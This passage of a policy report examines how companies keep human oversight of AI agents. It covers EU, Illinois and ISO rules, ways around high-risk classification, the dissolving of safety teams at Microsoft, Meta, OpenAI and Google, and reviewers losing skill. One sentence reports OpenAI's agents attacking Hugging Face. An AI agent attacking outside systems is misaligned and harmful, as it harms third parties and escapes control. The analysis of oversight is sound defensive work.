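A veto over launches loses much of its value if someone can quietly change an agent afterwards. Shariff (2026), an independent researcher, argues in *The Authority Resolution Framework* that agents shift power inside a company to whoever sets their goals and permissions. That person may be an engineer who isn't on the list of people authorized to make payment decisions. Shariff proposes auditing this control separately and scoring the gap between a company's documented authority and how people exercise it in practice.

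The score would draw on records of past decisions, an analysis of who influences whom, and structured interviews. It would be valid only if the business, technical and governance functions each confirmed it independently, because each can spot failures the others would miss. For instance, an engineer can tell whether the software enforces the nightly cap on payments, and the head of accounts payable knows whether her staff have found a way around it.

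Shariff presents the method as a research agenda and has not yet tried it in a company. The score may be a poor measure, since influence is hard to quantify and people with informal power have reason to play it down in an interview. Sign-off from three internal functions is also weaker than an outside audit, because all three answer to the same chief executive.

The underlying question is still worth answering, and a company can start without a score. An auditor could list every change made to the instructions, permissions and limits of twenty high-risk agents over the past six months. She would then check whether the agent register allows the person who made each change to make it. If an engineer raised the invoice agent's nightly cap because treasury asked him to in a chat message, the review gate had no effect, even though the register still shows the head of risk's signature.

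## What laws and outside auditors require

A company's managers can take back anything they give an oversight team, including its budget, veto and access to the board. Cutting the team is harder if someone outside the company requires the work.

Suppose the manufacturer also runs an agent that ranks job applicants. Three part-time reviewers check its rankings at a cost of €150,000 a year, and the agent saves the HR department €400,000. When money is short, the finance director can drop the reviewers and keep the agent. If the law requires competent people to oversee the agent, he has to drop both, which leaves the company €250,000 a year worse off, or break the law. Keeping the reviewers is then cheaper than breaking the law if:

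*yearly chance of a penalty × size of the penalty > yearly cost of the reviewers*

With a fine of €3 million, a 5% chance of a penalty is enough to justify the reviewers, but with a fine of €500,000, it takes a 30% chance. A legal duty that nobody checks therefore does little to protect the team. If the law's wording requires only one reviewer, the director can still cut the other two. A company should ask whether each law or standard requires named people, competence, authority, and time or money, and who checks compliance.

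### The EU AI Act after the Omnibus

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Those duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need outside safety checks, such as many medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the Omnibus, attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The new dates are fixed whether or not the standards are ready, so Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan on another extension. Still, a team hired to meet the August 2026 deadline has lost its main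 legal justification for sixteen months.

Article 26 contains the most important duty for deployers. Under its current wording, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a deployer of a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The manufacturer would have to identify particular people to oversee the applicant-ranking agent. A trainee who has never hired anyone would probably lack the competence, and a recruiter who needs her manager's permission to reject a ranking would lack the authority.

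Article 26 also gives the authority to stop a system a legal basis. If a deployer has reason to think that a system endangers people's health, safety or rights even when used as instructed, the deployer must suspend its use and promptly inform the supplier and the authorities. The deployer must also keep the system logs it controls for at least six months, and tell employees before using a high-risk system on them.

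Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that reviewers can understand its limits, spot malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. A deployer that buys an agent can use this list when it chooses a supplier.

A company that builds a high-risk agent for its own use is both provider and deployer, so it also needs a quality management system under Article 17. That system must cover resource management and set out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. Building an agent in-house can therefore give the oversight team a stronger legal claim to resources than buying one.

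Article 26 doesn't say how many people oversight takes or how long they should spend on it. Wang (2026) notes in *Final Authority in AI Governance* that it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A reviewer who checks 20 rankings a day and one who checks 400 could have the same training and authority, and only the requirement to provide "necessary support" might help the second. The Act comes closest to setting a headcount in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it, but the Act sets no minimum time for this check.

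Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to all agents, not only high-risk ones, but the Omnibus weakened it. Companies used to have to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who work with AI were sufficiently AI-literate. Now they must take measures to support the development of AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level. According to the Omnibus, the old duty burdened smaller companies in particular. A head of oversight can still cite Article 4 when asking for a training budget, but a short online course may be enough to comply.

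National authorities check compliance. In Germany, the Federal Network Agency has the main role and the financial regulator BaFin covers AI in regulated financial services, according to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026). For a large company, the fine for breaching Article 26 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the Act doesn't require deployers to have a yearly outside audit, so an understaffed review team may go unnoticed until somebody complains or gets hurt.

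Public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that score consumers' credit or price their life and health insurance must assess the effect on fundamental rights before first using most high-risk systems. They must describe the human oversight in the assessment and send the results to the authority. If a bank later cut its reviewers, its oversight would no longer match the description in its assessment.

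### Which company agents are high-risk

The Act classifies agents by their purpose, while a company's own risk tiers usually depend on how much a mistake would harm the company. The same agent can therefore be rated very differently under the two systems.

| Agent | High-risk under the Act? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks job applicants | Yes | Recruitment is on the Annex III list |
| Assigns work according to each employee's past behaviour | Yes | So is this way of allocating tasks |
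| Scores consumers who apply for credit | Yes | So is judging creditworthiness |
| Adjusts a power station to save fuel | Probably not | It optimises the plant and does not protect it |
| Writes the company's internal software | Usually not | The list does not cover it |
| Pays supplier invoices | No | The list does not cover it |

The invoice agent is in the manufacturer's highest tier, but Article 26 does not require the company to keep the clerks who check its payments. This is typical, because most AI belongs in the Act's minimal-risk tier, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. If ten of the 340 agents in the earlier example ranked job applicants or evaluated staff, the Act would require human oversight of those ten. A finance director could cut the reviewers of the other 330 without breaching Article 26.

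Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. They also consider its oversight rules a poor fit for systems designed to work largely without people. An agent takes many steps between human checks, and the rules don't specify how often those checks should happen.

An agent on the Annex III list can avoid the high-risk label if it poses no significant risk to people, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for someone else's assessment. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, a system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation isn't merely preparatory, and one that profiles people is always high-risk. An agent that converts CVs into a common format could qualify for the exemption, but one that scores applicants could not.

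The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) rule out two other apparent ways to avoid the high-risk category. Under the draft, classification depends on how much a system influences an employment decision, so a manager's signature under every ranking doesn't remove the agent from the category. The draft also treats several agents working together towards a high-risk purpose as one system, so a company can't avoid the category by splitting the work among them. The final version should appear by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. The guidelines won't be binding, and the European Commission plans separate ones on the duties of providers and deployers, which could clarify what "necessary support" means.

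A company can also avoid the new rules by putting a high-risk system into service before they apply. The rules then cover the system only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. The manufacturer could launch its ranking agent in November 2027 and avoid Article 26 until it significantly redesigns the agent. That might happen soon, since companies change agents often, but it isn't clear whether moving to a new version of the underlying model would count as a significant design change.

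### Singapore's framework and ISO/IEC 42001

Voluntary standards can cover the agents that the Act leaves out. The framework from Singapore's IMDA applies to agents in general. It suggests dividing responsibility among senior leaders, product teams, cybersecurity staff and users, and training the people who oversee agents to recognise common failures. Singapore's approach holds organisations accountable for the agents they deploy, as Wang also notes in a comparison of five jurisdictions. Wang works for a company and promotes his own scheme for approving agents' actions. IMDA doesn't set a staffing level, and no one inspects companies that claim to follow the framework. It is mainly useful to a head of oversight as a ready-made list.

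ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. It requires top management to assign responsibilities and authority, and to provide the resources the management system needs. The organisation must work out what competence its staff need, make sure they have it, and keep evidence. It must also run internal audits and have top management review the system regularly.

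A company can follow the standard without being certified, or pay a certification body to audit its work. The auditors first read the documents, including the scope of the system, the risk assessments and a list of the controls the company has chosen, with its reasons for leaving others out. They then visit or hold remote interviews, and check samples of records to see whether staff do what the documents describe. They normally return every year for a smaller audit and repeat the full one every three years. The company can lose its certificate if it doesn't fix a serious failure that the auditors find.

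At the manufacturer, an auditor might ask who is responsible for the invoice agent, how the clerks learned to review its payments, and when senior managers last discussed whether the team had enough people. She would not normally test the clerks with planted duplicates. A company whose clerks miss many duplicates could still have a certificate, because certification covers the management system rather than the performance of each agent or reviewer.

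The company also chooses the scope, so a certificate on its website may cover one product and none of its internal agents. But this freedom can help an oversight team. If the company writes into its management system that it tests reviewers with planted errors every month and acts when they miss more than a fifth, the auditor can ask for the results. If customers insist on the certificate, the company could lose sales by cutting the tests.

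### Rules for companies that build frontier models

AI laboratories use large numbers of their own agents, and some newer rules cover that use. Illinois's SB 315, which became law in 2026, is the first US law to require outside audits of large developers of frontier models (the most capable AI models). The audits apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). They are annual, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

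Each developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the framework must cover internal governance and the risks of using frontier models inside the company. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that the audit then tests compliance with the law's framework requirements. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from requiring companies to explain how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their risk management works.

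How many staff this protects depends heavily on what the developer has promised. If its framework commits twelve people to reviewing how its agents use their access to the training systems, an auditor can count them, but the auditor has much less to test if it commits only "appropriate staff". Precise promises are easier to break, so the law also gives developers a reason to avoid them. Ordinary failures, such as an agent paying a laboratory's supplier twice, fall outside the framework because they don't involve catastrophic risk.

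The penalties are small for companies of this size. Carahsoft, a technology distributor, lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. At $200,000 a year per reviewer, the maximum first penalty would pay for five reviewers for a year. Publicity may matter more, since the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the developer must also keep the report for the life of the model plus five years. This lets later staff and investigators see what the auditor found.

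The law's reporting duties could help an oversight team as much as the audit does. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an anonymous internal channel for employees to raise concerns. Employees who use it get monthly updates, and officers and directors get quarterly summaries. A manager who ignores a reviewer's warning would find it harder to hide it from the board.

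Other governments may follow Illinois or replace its rules. DLA Piper (2026) reports that a bipartisan federal draft would have the government license the organisations that audit large developers, and that Virginia is studying a similar scheme. Illinois can accept compliance with federal rules in place of its own if the federal rules are at least substantially equivalent, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

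The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models is more explicit about resources. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. They must also give the people responsible appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. In October the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) added a checklist for assigning these responsibilities, the part the Commission considered most in need of clarification. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026, and in November it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

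In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September 2026. They pledged to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord isn't legally enforceable, so a company could drop the auditor and damage only its reputation for keeping promises. The board committee could last longer, because US courts already expect directors to monitor their company's most critical risks. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let shareholders sue the directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell after a deadly listeria outbreak, partly because the board had no committee for food safety.

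| Instrument | People and authority | Competence | Time or money | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 | Particular people with authority | Required | "Necessary support" | National authorities, on no fixed schedule |
| AI Act, Article 4 | No | Measures to develop it | No | National authorities |
| Singapore's framework | Suggested roles | Suggested training | No figure | Nobody outside the company |
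| ISO/IEC 42001 | Assigned roles | Required, with evidence | The resources needed | A certification body, if the company hires one |
| Illinois SB 315 | As the developer's framework sets out | Law sets rules for auditors | As the developer's framework sets out | An outside auditor every year, and the attorney general |
| EU code of practice | Four assigned responsibilities | Access to knowledge | Appropriate staff, money and computing power | The European Commission |

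### Whether outside duties produce paperwork or capacity

None of these instruments sets a general minimum number of reviewers, and critics of such duties expect companies to respond with paperwork. A manufacturer could try to satisfy Article 26 by naming a clerk, sending her on a half-day course and adding "may stop the agent" to her job description, without giving her time to check what the agent does. Preparing the paperwork can also reduce oversight. If each member of a six-person team spends two days a week preparing evidence for auditors, the company loses the equivalent of 2.4 full-time reviewers.

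Defenders reply that a legal duty strengthens the head of oversight's position in budget discussions. She can tell the finance director that the company cannot legally run the agent without competent reviewers and that he would have to sign off on any breach, rather than having to argue that an incident might happen. She can also cite the documents, which record what the company promised when it had plenty of money.

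Since 2018, the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, has required public bodies and many companies that handle personal data on a large scale to appoint a data protection officer. It goes further than Article 26 of the EU AI Act in several ways. The company must give the officer the resources the job needs, and may not tell her how to do it or dismiss her for doing it. She reports directly to top management.

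The duty clearly created posts. In 2019 IAPP estimated that about 500,000 organisations in Europe had registered a data protection officer, although one outside officer can serve many of them. The law can also protect officers from dismissal. In 2018 the German company Leistritz dismissed its officer in a reorganisation that moved the work to an outside firm. German law allows dismissal only for serious cause. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that this extra protection was compatible with the GDPR, and Germany's Federal Labour Court then found the dismissal invalid.

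Legal protection did not always get data protection officers enough support. In 2023, data protection authorities from across Europe sent questionnaires to organisations and their officers and analysed about 17,500 replies. Most officers reported having the knowledge they needed, but the authorities also found some with too few resources, conflicting duties or no regular access to top management. Respondents may have understated these problems because they were answering a regulator. The shrinking privacy teams in ISACA's global survey also suggest that a company can keep the required officer while cutting the staff around her.

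The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, provides better evidence on outside checking. Managers of listed companies must report every year on whether their controls over financial reporting work. An outside auditor must also examine those controls, except at the smallest companies. The law could matter for the invoice agent if the manufacturer were listed in the US, because payment controls affect the accounts. However, the €280,000 in duplicate payments might be too small to count.

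*Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimates that exempt companies saved about $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. But some reported that their controls worked when they probably didn't, and left the weaknesses unrepaired, which led to an estimated loss of $719 million in future earnings. These totals are uncertain because the researchers had to estimate which companies had misreported, but they suggest that a company's own statement about its controls is much less reliable when no outsider tests it.

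Complying with the same law can also cost too much. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compared companies just above and just below the $75 million threshold at which the reporting duty first applied. These companies should otherwise be similar, which makes this a stronger design. Those that had to comply reported their earnings more cautiously but paid considerably higher audit fees, and on balance the duty lowered the market value of small companies. A company with only five agents would probably spend more on yearly audits of each one than the audits were worth.

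An outside auditor is also less useful if the company can choose a lenient one. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this in a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each plant hired and paid its own pollution auditor. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants they audited then polluted less. The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most.

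Developers in Illinois will hire their own auditors, as companies seeking ISO certification do. The Illinois law bars auditors with a financial interest in the developer and sets rules on auditors' competence and access. These rules should help, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Licensing auditors, as the federal draft proposes, would mean they could lose their licenses for being too lenient. Random rechecks would do more, because a lenient auditor would know that someone might repeat the tests.

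Regulators could also make companies disclose how many people they assign to oversight. South Korea already requires listed companies to report this number for internal control. In *The Effect of Human Resource Investment in Internal Control on the Disclosure of Internal Control Weaknesses* (2013), Choi, Choi and colleagues found that companies with a larger share of their employees in internal control disclosed fewer weaknesses. Better-run companies may hire more of these staff, so this doesn't prove that the staff prevented weaknesses. But a published number lets customers, investors and employees notice when a company halves its team.

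Even without a legal requirement, a company can write its target utilisation, the number of reviewers for high-risk agents and the share of planted errors those reviewers must catch into a document that an outside auditor already checks. Managers can still lower those figures later, just as the EU loosened Article 4 and American bank regulators dropped the yearly review of models in SR 26-2. But the managers would have to do it in writing, and the auditor could ask why.

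## How oversight teams are lost and what survives them

A company can lose internal oversight by closing the team, by losing the two or three people everyone relied on, or by passing the team's duties to departments that have other priorities. Reviewers can also stay in their posts and slowly lose the skill to judge an agent's work. An auditor can ask why a company has fewer reviewers than it promised, but can't recover what the missing reviewers knew.

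Loss of skill is the hardest loss to notice. If the manufacturer closed its oversight team, the head of accounts payable would find out as soon as she needed an approval. But when a clerk has read only the agent's summaries for two years and can no longer spot a duplicate invoice on her own, nobody can see the change because she is still in her job.

The best-documented losses are at technology companies. Many of these teams did research or advised product designers and never approved or stopped a deployed agent, so these cases are only indirect evidence about oversight teams, but they do show what companies keep when they reorganise this kind of work.

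### Microsoft kept its rules and closed the team that explained them

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team, which helped product designers anticipate harm from AI, had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022 cut it to about seven and moved most of the others elsewhere in the company. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* draws on audio of the meeting that followed, in which a vice president, John Montgomery, told staff that senior leaders wanted to get OpenAI's latest models to customers very quickly. He declined an employee's request to reconsider and said the team was not going away but "evolving", with more of its work moving into product teams. On 6 March 2023 Microsoft told the remaining members that it was closing the team.

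Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules, and the Responsible AI Standard the office published in 2022. It lost very few of its responsible AI staff. In May 2023 its president, Brad Smith, counted nearly 350 employees working on responsible AI, 129 of them full-time.

One former member described the loss differently, telling Platformer that product staff would read the office's principles and not know how to apply them, and that the team's job was to show them how. For example, the team warned that Bing Image Creator could imitate living artists and suggested blocking their names. Employees say Microsoft did not adopt the suggestion before the first launches, while Microsoft says it changed the tool in response to the team's concerns. The former members naturally think their work was important, and nobody has published how often the team changed a product.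 But the audio is good evidence that speed was the reason for the reorganisation.

The manufacturer could lose its oversight in the same way. If it closed the oversight team, a rule that the invoice agent must check for duplicates would survive, but someone would still have to know that suppliers sometimes renumber their bills.

### Meta moved its specialists into product groups

Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, which examined ethical concerns about its products, in September 2022, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2022). In a document for the UK's AI Safety Summit, held at the start of November 2023, Meta (2023) said it was continuing to invest in its Responsible AI team. On 18 November, Reuters (2023) reported that Meta was dispersing that team's members.

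Meta said it wanted the staff closer to the development of core products. It moved most of them to its generative AI group and some to AI infrastructure, and said those in generative AI would continue to support responsible AI work across the company. This explanation doesn't strictly contradict Meta's earlier statement, because Meta kept the people, but anyone who read the earlier statement would have expected the team to still exist three weeks later.

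A list of transferred employees doesn't show how much of their old work they still do. If 20 specialists each spend one day a week on it, the company has the equivalent of four full-time specialists, and they could lose even that day during a busy launch. Meta did not publish how much time its transferred employees spent on their old work.

Hiring a team from outside can fail even faster. In June 2026, Meta recruited the founders and staff of Virtue AI, a start-up that tested and secured AI agents. About four months later they were gone, according to People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team*. Meta blamed different ways of working and said it remained committed to safety. New specialists can hardly learn a company's systems in four months, let alone teach anyone else.

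### Team closures at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a research team that would work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured. It said the team's work was separate from making current products such as ChatGPT safe.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to 20%. Executives routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips. One source said nobody had defined the promise, so it could have meant 5% a year for four years, or almost nothing until the fourth year. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not comment. But Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, said publicly that it had sometimes struggled for computing power.

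Both leaders left in the same week in May 2024, and OpenAI then dissolved the team and reassigned its remaining staff of about 25. Kahn's sources said Sutskever had been the only member with enough influence to argue for the team's resources. They also said he had stopped directing it the previous November, after he voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Altman returned. The team therefore seems to have lost its influence about six months before OpenAI dissolved it.

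Some of the work continued. Gizmodo (2024), citing Wired, reported that OpenAI had folded the team into its wider research under another co-founder, John Schulman. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company needed rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. Kahn interpreted this as a shift from theorising about future models towards testing models under development. Schulman left in August. That month Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the staff working on the safety of very advanced AI had left.

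OpenAI has reorganised its safety work several times since then.

| When | Team | What happened | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment | OpenAI dissolved it | Other research teams |
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness, which advised on preparing for very capable AI | OpenAI dissolved it when its head left | Other teams |
| Early 2026 | Mission Alignment, which promoted the company's stated mission | OpenAI dissolved it | Its seven staff moved to other teams |
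| July 2026 | Safety teams in general | They began reporting to a new vice president of research and safety | The same teams |
| End of July 2026 | Preparedness, which assessed catastrophic risks | Disputed | Senior staff for each type of risk |

When OpenAI dissolved Mission Alignment, its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that by August he had left the company, as had the head of safety systems and a former leader of safety teams. One Axios source described the wider wave of executive departures as an overdue removal of weak leaders. Altman explained the departures of safety researchers over the years differently, saying in an interview cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* that his outlook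 didn't fit well with much traditional AI safety work.

The Preparedness team is the closest of these to an oversight team, because it assessed OpenAI's own models. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it a few weeks after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI told Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026) that the team still existed and that the research leaders for cyber, biological and chemical risks and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety. Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle these subjects separately. Whether anyone still looks at a model's risks as a whole is more important than whether the team has kept its name, but an outsider can't tell from these accounts.

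More people left OpenAI in the autumn. The company dismissed three researchers it accused of passing confidential information to an AI safety organisation. David Robinson, who worked on safety at OpenAI, resigned and criticised the company's culture and approach to safety, according to Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию*.

Google kept its team but changed who it reports to. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) describes a plan to move about 90 people from its AI laboratory to the division responsible for lobbying and public policy. Staff worried that the move would make the team less independent and less able to find risks in new models. Google said the team would keep its headcount, computing power and access, according to Darth Sahara's *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026). That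 would preserve almost everything an oversight team needs, but the team would lose its distance from people who want good news about the models.

### When oversight depends on persuasion

Sutskever's influence is an extreme example of a common problem. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin, Smart and Katila, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people who worked on AI ethics in technology companies. It calls them "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to win support for each new practice themselves, often one product team at a time.

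The interviewees' companies had published principles, but these had little connection with what product teams did. Launch dates took priority, and the benefits of ethics work were hard to show in the metrics that decided bonuses and promotions. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships the work depended on. An interviewee who had spent a year gaining a product manager's trust could lose the benefit of it when the manager moved to another job.

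Raising a problem was therefore a personal risk, because someone who delayed a launch might damage her career. The researchers found that this risk weighed most heavily on people from marginalised backgrounds. At the manufacturer, an analyst with a written veto can point to the rule when the sales director is angry with her. Without the veto, she has to persuade him and is personally responsible for the refusal. When she resigns, her successor has no relationship with him and no rule to cite.

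The study is small, and people with frustrating jobs may have been more willing to talk. One of the four researchers also worked at Google, which gave the group inside knowledge but not full independence. The interviews can't show how common the problem is, but they explain well why a team can lose most of its influence while all its posts are still filled.

### How fast organisations forget

Economists have measured organisational forgetting in factories, where output is easy to count. *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (Argote, Beckman and Epple, 1990) studied the American shipyards that built Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War. Workers needed fewer hours per ship as a yard gained experience, but the gains faded quickly when production slowed. The paper estimates that a yard that stopped building would have kept only about 3% of its know-how after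 a year.

That figure is probably far too low. Thompson (2007) used better data in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* and estimated the loss at roughly 4% to 6% a month, which leaves about half to three-fifths after a year. Argote and colleagues also found no clear sign that staff turnover caused the forgetting. Shipyards had divided the work into simple, repeated tasks, so a new welder could quickly replace one who left. Reviewing agents depends more on individual judgement, so departures may do more damage to oversight teams, but nobody has measured this.

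Written procedures seem to reduce the damage from turnover. In *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance*, Ton and Huckman (2008) followed the stores of a large American retailer for four years. On average, higher turnover was associated with lower profit margins and worse customer service. Stores whose managers closely followed standard procedures did not show this pattern. Good managers may both follow procedures and cope well with departures, so the procedures may explain only part of the difference.

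Open-source software provides evidence about losing founders. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) examined 1,932 popular projects and found 315 that had lost all of their core developers. New people took over 128 of these, or 41%. The newcomers said that lack of time and trouble getting permission to change the code had made this difficult. A company can easily prevent the permission problem by giving deputies the necessary access before anyone leaves.

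### Reviewers who stay but lose their skill

The most direct evidence that experts lose skill by relying on AI comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that introduced software to highlight possible growths in the bowel, but where doctors still did some examinations without it (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). The researchers compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after.

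Doctors working without the software found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If the software caused the fall, a few months of using it made experienced specialists about a fifth less likely to find a growth without help.

The study can't establish that. It was observational, so the patients in the two periods may have differed. The clinics also did many more examinations in the second period, which may have left doctors more tired or hurried. Even with the software, doctors in the second period found adenomas in about 25% of examinations, which was also below their earlier unaided rate. Since such software usually raises detection, something else had probably changed as well. The result is a good reason to test reviewers, but the 6-point fall is a poor estimate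 of how much skill they will lose.

Someone who reviews an agent's work faces a similar risk if another AI model highlights suspicious items for her. She may get better at judging the highlighted items while losing the habit of looking at the rest. Planting errors that the model doesn't highlight would show whether this is happening.

A company can also run out of skilled reviewers if it stops training beginners. Many people learn to recognise a bad invoice by processing thousands of ordinary ones, which is the work companies give to agents. In August 2026 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

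Economists disagree about how much of that gap AI caused. Other possible causes are the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, and overhiring by technology companies during the pandemic. In their 2025 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly accounted for these by comparing workers within the same firm and leaving out technology firms, and the gap remained. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, 2025) also found that junior employment fell at firms that adopted AI, mainly because they hired fewer people, but those firms may have differed from the rest in other ways. In 2025, Yale's Budget Lab found no unusual disruption in the American labour market as a whole, though a study that broad could easily miss a change among 22-year-olds.

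Whatever the cause, the effect on oversight would take years to appear. Suppose the company with 47 reviewers loses five a year and replaces them with people who have done the underlying work for five years. If half of its beginners stay that long, it has to hire ten beginners a year. If it cuts that to eight, it still has enough reviewers for the first five years, but then the shortage grows by one reviewer a year. Ten years after the cut, it is five reviewers short. It could recruit them from other companies, unless those have cut back too. AI tools might also train beginners faster, but a company should check this by testing beginners without the tools before relying on it.

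### What helps oversight outlast its designers

The costs in this table assume 47 reviewers who each cost $200,000 and provide 880 hours of review a year.

| Measure | What it preserves | Rough yearly cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written mandate | The right to refuse, stop agents and read records | $10,000 for two weeks of drafting | Moderate, from shops |
| Recorded reasons | Why each limit exists | $60,000 for 15 minutes on each of 1,000 decisions | Weak |
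| Deputies | The ability to decide when a leader is away | $50,000 for two people, one day a fortnight | Moderate, from open-source software |
| Overlapping handovers | Doubts and unfinished problems | $60,000 for two weeks with each of seven leavers | Fairly strong, from hospitals |
| Rotation | Knowledge that several people share | $130,000 for 16 people at half speed for a month | Weak |
| Practice without AI | Unaided judgement | $510,000 for half a day a month each | Suggestive, from medicine and aviation |
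| Drills | The ability to stop an agent quickly | $90,000 for two hours a quarter each | Fairly strong, from training research |
| Staffing floor | Enough reviewers for the agents | Nothing extra until the company falls below it | Mixed, from hospitals |

Together, these measures cost about $900,000, or 9% of the company's $10 million oversight budget. Practice without AI accounts for more than half of that, so a company short of money could start with the other measures and reserve unaided practice for people who review high-stakes agents.

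A mandate should give powers to roles rather than named people, and senior management should sign it. The team should also record the reason for each rule, so that a successor can tell whether to keep or remove it. The entry for the invoice agent's nightly cap could read: "Added after 140 duplicate payments. Remove only when the duplicate check has handled split orders for six months." Such records are useful only if people can find them, and there is little research on whether they prevent mistakes.

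The evidence on handovers comes from *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014). Nine children's hospitals in North America trained doctors to hand over patients in a fixed format, and medical errors fell by 23%. The researchers compared each hospital only with its own past, and handing over at the end of a shift is simpler than handing over a job after resigning. The format is still worth copying because it covers what might go wrong next and has the person taking over repeat the main points back.

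Rotating staff means that several people understand each agent, but work slows after every move. A less disruptive option comes from American bank regulators, who have long recommended that staff in sensitive posts take two consecutive weeks off a year. The leave is meant to expose fraud, but it also shows which decisions nobody else can make.

Reviewers could practise unaided by working through old cases with known answers and no AI summary. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) suggests which skills to practise. It tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator and found that their hand control had mostly survived long use of automation. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. Reviewers may likewise forget how to work out that a payment is wrong, even though they still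 know how to reject it.

Drills have to be frequent. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 53 articles and found that people lost a lot of skill after a year without practice. Written instructions help too. In *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists* (Arriaga, Bader and colleagues, 2013), surgical teams in simulated emergencies missed 6% of the critical steps with a checklist and 23% without one.

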